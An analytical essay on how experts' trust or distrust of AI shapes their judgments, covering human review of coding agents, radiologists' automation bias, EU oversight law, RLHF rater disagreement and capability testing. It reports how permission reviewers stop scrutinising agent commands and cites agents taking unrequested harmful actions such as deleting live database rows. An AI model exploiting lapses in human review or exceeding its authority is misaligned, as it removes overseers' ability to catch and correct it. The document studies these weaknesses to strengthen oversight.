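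Among engineers, the label seems to damage the author's reputation more than the work's. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. Those who thought its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower but rated the code almost the same (6.90, against 7.02 without AI). Dataconomy reports that the difference in code ratings was not statistically significant. According to Tech Monitor, engineers who hadn't adopted AI themselves were the harshest. That fits the idea that identity matters, though people who already had a low opinion of AI would also be less likely to adopt it.

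Labels can have a larger effect where quality is a matter of taste. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), swapping the "human" and "AI" labels on literary passages changed how often people chose a passage by 13.7 percentage points. The experiment did not establish whether those people had any literary expertise.

Researchers have tested how labels affect professionals, but not professionals judging an AI system they knew well. The effects on doctors and engineers were modest and varied in direction. They could change a close decision, but they are unlikely to change a verdict from "reliable" to "a waste of time".

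### What people pass on

People tend to share results that surprise them, and different circles find different things surprising. Suppose a system succeeds at 80% of tasks. In one circle, people post one in 20 of their successes and one in 100 of their failures. The share of successes among the posts is then

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.01) = 95%

In another circle, people post one in 100 of their successes and one in 20 of their failures, and the share is 44%. Even if every post is true, a reader who follows only one circle will get the wrong idea.

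Summaries of research can be just as selective. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts claiming that METR's follow-up had found an 18% productivity boost. METR had called the data behind that figure unreliable. Anyone who still cites the 19% slowdown as a fact about today's tools makes the opposite mistake. These examples show that selective sharing happens, but not how much it influences experts, who can also try the system themselves.

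### Experts who changed their minds

Many sceptical experts have publicly changed their minds after seeing good results, so pride and prior beliefs alone don't explain their verdicts. In April 2023 Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, gave ChatGPT twenty questions and was unimpressed. He described its skill as learning "how to fake it", according to cusy's *Don Knuth names his latest work after Claude.ai*. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

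The problem concerns a network of m³ points with three arrows leaving each point. The task is to divide the arrows into three loops, each of which visits every point once. Claude found a method for odd values of m on its 31st attempt, after about an hour. Knuth had not used Claude himself. A friend, Filip Stappers, had put the question to it, restarted it after errors and repeatedly reminded it to keep notes. Knuth wrote the proof that the method works, and Claude got stuck on even values. (GPT-5.4 Pro later wrote a 14-page proof of a method for those.)

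Several programmers changed their minds after using the tools directly. Before writing *I was wrong about AI Coding* (2025), Arslan had used Vim, a text-based code editor, for almost 23 years and didn't want to leave it for an AI editor. Another developer's steadily improving examples made him reconsider, and in March 2025 he tried Claude Code, which he could run alongside Vim. In *One week with Claude Code* (2026), jmmv describes being "grumpy" about receiving bloated AI-written code from other people, but "uncomfortably excited" to use Claude Code more after a week with a subscription. In COMBINE Lab's *A skeptic's guide to generative AI coding* (2026), a University of Maryland teacher recalls testing AI tools on his own class projects. They either failed or produced work that he thought should embarrass an undergraduate. A few successes and the opinions of colleagues he respected began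 to change his view.

Karpathy's change was unusually fast. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and by December the proportions had reversed. His verdict on the models had changed, but he kept many of his criticisms. He said they still made unchecked assumptions, rarely asked for clarification and sometimes wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, so he advised people to "watch them like a hawk".

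These people had not necessarily been wrong before. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates a turning point in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. In *AI coding tools*, Furrow recalls a colleague comparing his new enthusiasm to *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Furrow replied that he hadn't changed. He had criticized the tools while they didn't work for him and enjoyed them once they did. On this account, most of the reversals show experts updating their views as the tools improved, which is encouraging because biased assimilation would have made them slower to notice the improvement.

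Published accounts of conversion are a selective sample too, because someone who tries an agent for a week and still dislikes it has less of a story to tell. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* offers somewhat broader evidence, from a survey of more than 300 software developers in the winter of 2025–26. Most described a shift like that of one senior engineer, a sceptic whom Claude Code had won over "overnight".

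A change of mind can also replace one misjudgement with another. Arslan was won over in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial felt faster but were working more slowly. He may have been right about his own work, but his enthusiasm isn't evidence that he was. Newport's engineer guessed that a week's task now took two days, the same kind of estimate that the developers got wrong. Knuth's new opinion has firmer support because it depended on whether Claude's method worked, not on how much time it saved. He proved that it worked, and within days another mathematician had checked the proof by computer.

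## How trust changes what human reviewers catch

Knuth had time to prove that Claude's method worked. An overseer, a person whose job is to check, approve or stop what an AI system does, often has seconds and incomplete evidence. For example, a programmer has to click yes or no before an agent runs a command. A programmer who thinks the agent almost never fails needs a stronger reason to click no.

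*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling two similar-looking things apart. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) set out the standard terms in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. For a reviewer, stopping a dangerous action is a hit, approving one is a miss, and stopping a harmless action is a false alarm.

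Two separate things determine how many of each a reviewer makes. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The threshold is how suspicious an action has to look before the reviewer stops it. A lower threshold brings more hits but also more false alarms, and only better sensitivity can bring more hits without them. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate itself, which is a different quantity.)

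### Where to put the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common dangerous actions are. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, and let L be the strength of the evidence: how many times likelier a dangerous action is to look like this than a harmless one. Before the reviewer looks, the odds of danger are p/(1 − p). Afterwards they are L × p/(1 − p). Stopping the action is worthwhile if those odds are higher than the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, so the reviewer should stop it when

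L > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Reviewers don't know p, so they have to use what they believe about it, and a reviewer who trusts the system believes p is low.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. A trusting reviewer thinks one action in 600 is dangerous, so they stop an action only when L is above 599/100, or about 6. A distrustful reviewer thinks the figure is one in 140 and stops any action with L above 1.4. The table assumes both are equally good at telling the actions apart, and that the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The last column measures harm in units of one false alarm.

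| Reviewer | Believed rate of danger | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 in 600 | 14% | 4.3 | 15 | 445 |
| Well calibrated | 1 in 200 | 47% | 2.7 | 119 | 385 |
| Distrustful | 1 in 140 | 60% | 2.0 | 199 | 399 |

Dangerous actions are rare, and the two reviewers' estimates of how likely they are differ by a factor of about four. Yet the trusting reviewer catches 14% of them and the distrustful reviewer catches 60%. The distrustful reviewer does better overall if missing one dangerous action is worse than raising about 80 false alarms, and otherwise the trusting reviewer does.

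Experience may not correct the trusting reviewer. Someone who catches 14% of the five dangerous actions in every thousand notices fewer than one, so the system looks even safer than the one in 600 they expected. Unless the missed actions cause visible trouble later, the reviewer will see their trust as justified. The distrustful reviewer sees evidence against their distrust, because 199 of the 202 actions they stop turn out to be harmless. "Disbelievers" like those in the drone experiments may tolerate so many false alarms for a long time, but other people will probably start approving actions with less scrutiny.

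Even the well-calibrated reviewer misses more than half of the dangerous actions, so accurate trust is not enough. If that reviewer's sensitivity doubled (putting the two bell curves twice as far apart), the reviewer would catch 78% of the dangerous actions and block only 79 harmless ones. The total cost would fall from 385 to 188, a far larger improvement than either of the other reviewers could get by correcting their beliefs.

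### A higher threshold or less attention

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a well-known laboratory experiment on visual search, cutting the share of pictures that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the proportion of missed targets from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect, and it has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which tests one remedy, planting known targets among the real ones.

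*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) shows how much professionals' judgments can shift. The study used mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the hospital's radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. Three radiologists who read the same mammograms for the study caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Nobody had told them that half the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed that cancer was common and unconsciously lowered their thresholds for flagging a mammogram.

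A lower threshold can't be the whole explanation. Under the bell-curve assumption, radiologists as good as the original ones at telling the two groups apart could have caught 81% of the cancers while still clearing about 94% of the healthy women. The study radiologists worked without earlier images or biopsy histories, which probably made the two groups harder to distinguish.

Rare targets seem to affect attention too. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes baggage-screening research which found that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one and also look at fewer of the objects in each image. A screener can therefore miss a knife because they never looked at it, rather than because they applied a high threshold for reporting it.

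The hit rate alone can't distinguish the two problems. The trusting reviewer in the table reads everything and stops only what looks very suspicious, which catches 14% of dangerous actions and blocks 15 harmless ones. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 14% of actions at random has the same hit rate but blocks 139 harmless actions. Telling the first reviewer that failures are more common than they think would help, but the second needs a break or fewer things to review.

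Researchers have the same difficulty explaining why people who watch for rare events get worse over time. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes an argument that much of the decline comes from a rising threshold, not a loss of sensitivity. False alarms should distinguish the two, but they are often too rare to be useful. If a person already makes no false alarms, a higher threshold can only reduce hits, which looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* reports a test in which people watched a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group, the researchers added the names of animals without four legs as decoys, which were tempting enough to cause false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the threshold had still risen over time but sensitivity hadn't fallen.

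### Clicking "approve"

The largest published test of people reviewing an AI agent comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to run commands, but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. If 995 of every 1,000 actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users will push back on Claude when they have something worth reading. But people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, and they seldom have preferences about routine actions such as listing the files in a folder.

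Many users had stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

To find out what reviewers catch, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused permission. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already dealt with 50 or more requests.

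Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for the testers, so we can't fully tell whether they had raised their threshold for rejecting a request or had stopped paying attention. After fifty harmless requests in a row, a sensible reviewer would expect the next one to be harmless and raise their threshold. But a clearly dangerous command is such strong evidence that a reviewer who read it would stop it even with a high threshold, so most of the testers probably didn't read it or didn't understand it. The 5% is also close to the 3% of requests that ordinary users reject. If the testers rejected harmless requests about as often, then by the end of a long session they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

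There are several reasons not to apply the 13.6% to expert users. Anthropic published it to defend replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so the company had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, which alone would make them stop less often under the threshold formula. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

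People working on their own projects miss things too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. An AI model graded the sessions, and flagged sessions are bound to be worse than average, so we can't infer from this figure how often such actions get through in ordinary use.

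The testers in the experiment were also not asked what they thought of Claude. The results show that people can approve nearly everything, but not whether those who trusted Claude more also missed more.

### Do experienced users supervise less or better?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

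Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. On its own, the first pair of figures looks like complacency, with people no longer checking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster.

Anthropic's interpretation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. New users can stop a command they dislike by refusing permission, but users who have switched off permission requests can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if experienced users objected to the same things as before, or to somewhat fewer. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In about 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing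 too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone.

If experienced users were aiming their supervision better, they would concentrate it on the hardest and riskiest work. Anthropic's data on software that other companies build with its models show little sign of this. Some form of human oversight covered 87% of actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. But these figures don't separate new users from experienced ones, and a complex task may have too many steps for anyone to approve each one.

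Trust also may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code required manual approval by default, and Anthropic points out that some users may have just changed the settings to suit them as they learned how the product worked. The survivorship problem in Anthropic's comparison of newer and older users applies here too, since people who distrust Claude are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

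The study counted how often each group interrupted Claude, not how many of its mistakes they stopped, so it can't be used to decide between complacency and better supervision. Both could easily be true of the same person. A programmer who watches the overall direction of the work will notice an agent that is stuck or solving the wrong problem, but could still miss a single destructive command in the middle of a long run. Giving up permission requests may not reduce safety much for that programmer if, by the fiftieth request, they would have caught only one dangerous command in twenty.

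### Radiologists and wrong advice

Radiology offers better evidence on experts because researchers can compare a radiologist's decision with the patient's actual diagnosis. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists read mammograms on their own, then read them again at least six weeks later with advice from a commercial AI system set up for ordinary screening. With the advice, they caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, and cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. The advice helped them recognize 16 cancers they had missed, but they dismissed 39 they had caught on their own. In the individual readings, they withdrew a suspicion 168 times after seeing the AI's advice and added one only six times. In 57 of those 168 cases, the woman had cancer.

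Wrong advice can do much more damage than this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
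|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The run of correct suggestions at the start may have contributed, since early successes raise trust, but every participant saw the same run, so the experiment can't show how much. The experiment didn't use a real product, and a system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor one.

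A smaller study of brain scans found the same pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, dangerous bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

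Experience looks much less useful in the largest of these studies. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists' estimates of the probability of each of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, made with and without AI. Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse. Years of experience didn't predict who would benefit, and neither did specializing in chest radiology, previous use of AI tools, or skill without AI.

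The AI's accuracy did matter. When its estimate was within 20 percentage points of the truth, the radiologists' own estimates improved by an average of 0.7 points, but when it was off by more than 80 points, theirs got worse by about 17. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists struggle to tell good AI predictions from bad ones.

These results may not conflict. Dratsch and colleagues measured resistance to wrong advice, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall benefit from advice that was mostly close to the truth. A veteran who gives little weight to AI advice will be hurt less by wrong advice but also helped less by correct advice, and the two effects could cancel out. This is a guess, because Yu and colleagues did not report how experience affected the response to wrong advice alone.

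Other research suggests that less experienced readers gain more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found this in several studies but reports that many of them had only one reader in some experience groups. Yu and colleagues identify another problem with studies that compare readers by skill. A radiologist who does badly on a set of images partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, with or without AI. If researchers use the same images to measure both a reader's skill and the benefit of AI, the weakest readers will seem to benefit most. Yu and colleagues produced this false pattern with their own data, and it disappeared when they measured skill and benefit on separate sets of cases.

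So a hospital can't safely choose its overseers by seniority or familiarity with AI. Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist performs with the system on cases like the ones they will see at work.

### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers to limit the risks of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The current text of *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, overrule that output and stop the system. They must also be able to keep in mind that people may rely on the output too much or without thinking, a tendency the article calls automation bias.

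None of this applies yet. In July, the EU published amendments that postponed the original date for most high-risk systems, 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the requirements now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The same amendments weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

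In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticize the Act's wording on automation bias because they doubt that awareness is enough. They see a considerable risk that providers will just tell overseers that the bias exists. They also point out that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, although many of the causes are in the workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital or employer using the system decides how many cases each person reviews, how long they get and what training they receive. Another article requires these organizations to choose competent, trained overseers but doesn't mention automation bias.

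Signal detection suggests another reason for doubt. A warning about over-reliance mainly makes people more suspicious, which lowers their threshold. That would help the trusting reviewer in the table but make the distrustful one worse, and it wouldn't improve either one's ability to tell a dangerous action from a harmless one. Improving that ability takes clearer information and enough time to use it, which the other parts of Article 14 partly address. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, report inconsistent benefits even from training overseers and from showing them how confident the system is.

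Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may try to comply by making overseers too sceptical. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred this kind of error because it leaves the decision with a human. But the error may harm someone else, such as a patient whose doctor overrules a correct AI diagnosis.

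Enforcing the rule will be difficult too. One bad decision rarely proves that an overseer was biased, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on psychologists who examine the working conditions, for example by checking from time stamps whether people spent long enough on each case. Sometimes there is no agreed right answer. In one of their examples, a provider states that its hiring software is fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer might still reasonably consider that result fair, and discrimination law doesn't have to follow the provider's 80% rule. A court would have to decide whether the software was wrong before it could decide whether the overseer had relied on it too much.

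## When divided experts rate and test models

A reviewer who approves a bad action usually affects one piece of work, but experts who rate a model's answers during training affect how it answers everyone. Experts who test the model influence what companies and governments think it can do. If these experts disagree about AI, their disagreement can affect the model's behavior or its published scores.

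### How ratings become a reward

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better answer from each of many pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, which scores answers to predict these choices, and train the original model to produce answers that score highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the method assumes both that raters have real preferences and that combining their choices recovers a true signal when they disagree.

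Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r is each answer's reward, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A. If the rewards are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of choosing either answer. Raters can still choose differently, but as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, the formula treats their differences as random bias around one shared value. It doesn't allow for two groups with opposite opinions.

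Suppose half the raters trust the system and choose a confident answer, A, over a cautious one, B, 90% of the time. The other half choose A only 20% of the time. A reward model fitted to the first group alone would score A 2.20 higher than B, and one fitted to the second would score A 1.39 lower. With the groups pooled, A wins 55% of comparisons, and the model scores it only log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher. It therefore rates the two answers as almost equally good, although neither group considers them close. The pooled gap is also only about half the average of the two groups' gaps, which is 0.41.

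A change in the mix of raters can easily reverse such a small gap. If the first group's share of the ratings falls from 50% to 40%, A wins only 48% of comparisons and B gets the higher reward, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

When raters compare more than two answers, the majority's favourite can miss out on the highest reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry rewards are closely connected to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank a confident answer first, a cautious one second and a refusal last, while 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the confident answer last. The confident answer beats each of the others 60% of the time. The cautious answer beats the confident one 40% of the time and the refusal every time, which averages 70%.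 If raters compare every pair equally often, the cautious answer gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer the confident one. That may be a sensible compromise, but the developer may not realize that it results from the formula.

In practice, reward models often score one answer well above the other even when raters are divided. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two sets of preference data in which several people judged each pair of answers. Among pairs where at least one rater had a strong preference, raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of cases in one set and 24% in the other. Yet the gap between reward models' scores was about as large on the disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Developers often train reward models on the majority's choice, which would treat a 55% majority like a unanimous one, but models trained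 on every individual rating had the same problem. A language model trained on such rewards will learn to give the answers that one side prefers.

### How often expert graders agree

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on professional work from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled AI output with a human professional's work, spending more than an hour on average on each comparison. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties weren't allowed, coin flips would agree 50% of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

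How often experts agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual criticisms from reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists judging the same AI-written criticism agreed 87.6% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.3% of the time on how significant it was. The significance question had three possible answers instead of two, which makes chance agreement less likely, but a large gap remained after correcting for chance (0.84 against 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement).

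Experts who give a single score to a complicated piece of work can differ widely. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), trained graders marked business school cases, and only 46.7% of pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Scores for one case ranged from 0% to 100%, although the graders used different marking schemes. Two experts in *MedSkillAudit* (2026) gave the same rank to only 28 of 75 add-on skills for medical research agents.

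Disagreement between expert raters matters more when researchers are trying to measure a small difference. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the four raters agreed only moderately about individual cases, but all four rated the AI above the human audiologists. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' ratings differed by an average of 0.67 points, more than the 0.39-point improvement under study.

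### Taste, facts and trust

Two raters may disagree because they like different things, because one noticed an error the other missed, or because one trusts AI more than the other. Only the last of these causes follows directly from opposite verdicts on the system.

Raters often disagree because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that divided raters and found that answer length played a part in 38% of them in one collection and 44% in the other, while errors played a part in 14% and 24%. Some requests were also vague enough to have two reasonable interpretations.

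Experts also disagree more when information is missing. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met specific criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, but genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Physicians may have been filling the gaps with different assumptions about the patient. However, missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

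The same data provide rough evidence that general distrust of AI had little effect on grades, at least when physicians applied specific criteria that left little room for an overall opinion. A physician who distrusted AI would presumably fail more answers of every kind, but differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades.

Broader ratings leave experts more room to disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Even after the psychiatrists had a 90-minute session to align their standards, differences between the responses accounted for only about 27% of the variation in their ratings. They disagreed most about responses that involved hallucinations or suicidal thoughts.

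One of the psychiatrists gave 92% of the responses 2 out of 5 for making the AI's limits clear, because hardly any reminded the user that the response came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and avoid claiming to be therapy, and gave an average of 3.8. Jafari and colleagues say the psychiatrists' existing opinions on whether and how AI should be used in mental health partly shaped their ratings. Such opinions are close to general distrust of AI, but the psychiatrists disagreed more about its proper role than about how well it works. The study had only three psychiatrists.

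The best direct evidence comes from people who weren't experts. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who liked AI missed more of its errors, and sceptics rejected more correct figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a more reliable system, their false alarms would have cost them more. (Whether the first three figures were right or wrong made no difference to later judgements, which is further evidence that early errors don't always leave a lasting impression.)

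Raters' attitudes to AI are linked to their judgements even when there is a right answer, but nobody seems to have shown this for experts whose ratings train a model. Comparing answers in pairs should limit the effect, because a rater who underrates every AI answer by half a point will still prefer the same one of any two. Distrust changes the reward only if the rater applies it unevenly, for example by marking down confident answers more than cautious ones.

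GDPval doesn't have this protection, because it compares AI work with human work. Its graders could sometimes have guessed which work was the AI's, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader with a low opinion of AI could then have marked that work down. However, in the experiments with radiologists and engineers, an "AI" label had only modest and inconsistent effects on the professionals.

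### Keeping disagreement or resolving it

The main argument for keeping disagreement in the data is that an average may match no rater's judgment. If developers average the psychiatrists' scores, the model learns a standard that none of them would apply to a patient. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend training methods that preserve the differences. Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, and it was better than standard reward models at recognizing pairs of answers that people disagree about. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes "jury learning", a method that keeps dissenting raters' views instead of reducing them to one majority label.

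Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect the trained model. They collected ratings of 1,761 AI responses from 1,095 members of the public and used the ratings to train seven fairly small models to be less toxic.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
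|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Average for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

The last row is a poor test of consensus. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement would leave only about 260 responses to learn from. It is fairer to compare averaging with using one rater's rating, because both give one label per response, and averaging did much better. But averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it hides the disagreement. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using everyone's ratings, but not for the stronger claim that developers have to preserve each rater's view.

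The case for resolving disagreement is strongest for facts. If one doctor notices a dangerous dose and another misses it, keeping both ratings teaches the model that the dose is half acceptable. Resolving such disputes can work. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts judged sources using written standards they hadn't helped develop. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.83 for classifying the type of source and 0.69 on a second standard, just above the researchers' minimum of 0.67. A senior expert settled the remaining disagreements.

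Written standards can also produce agreement by settling a question of values in advance. A rule that chatbots must always remind people they are AI would have made the psychiatrists' scores more similar without changing their opinions.

It makes sense to keep disagreements over taste and values in the ratings data, and to resolve disagreements over facts. There is little reason to keep the influence of a rater's general opinion of AI, which is neither a preference about the answer nor evidence that the answer is right. But raters usually choose an answer without giving a reason, so the developer can't tell which kind of disagreement it was.

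### How effort changes a test result

Experts who test what a model can do have to decide how hard to try. An evaluator who expects little may stop early, record a low score and take it as confirmation of that expectation. An evaluator who expects more may give the same model better tools and more time, and record a much higher score.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown how large the difference can be. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in hours of work for a skilled person. Its standard tests stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million increased this length from about 2 hours to 14 for the most capable models, and made progress over the past year look about 60% faster. That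 would shorten AISI's earlier estimate of how often the length doubles from every 4.7 months to about every three.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the hardest work first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

AISI had already said that the limit understated what models could do. It kept the limit because, without one, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate the length, so low expectations didn't cause the low estimate. The case shows that effort can change an official result sevenfold, but nobody seems to have tested whether sceptical evaluators put in less effort.

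Giving models more tokens doesn't always raise their scores much. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. Average scores rose by 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and by 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores rose by only about 0.3 points on a programming benchmark, where the usual budget was already large, and on HealthBench, where it was small.

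According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR treats its published estimates of how long a task models can do as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a very large difference. But METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that quadrupling one model's budget to 32 million tokens made hardly any difference. A sceptic's low score may therefore be accurate, and evaluators can check by raising the budget to see whether the score changes.

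### When a test gives more help than users get

Intensive testing can also make a model look better than it will be in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to each question and counted the best one. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't give that feedback.

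Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often produced a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient who read only the final answer would have got a worse answer than the headline score suggests.

GDPval has a similar problem. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly and giving it some better tools raised its win rate against human professionals by 5 percentage points. A user who didn't know to ask for such checks would miss some of that gain. The test also gives the model all the context it needs for each task, while real clients and managers often leave things out. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context.

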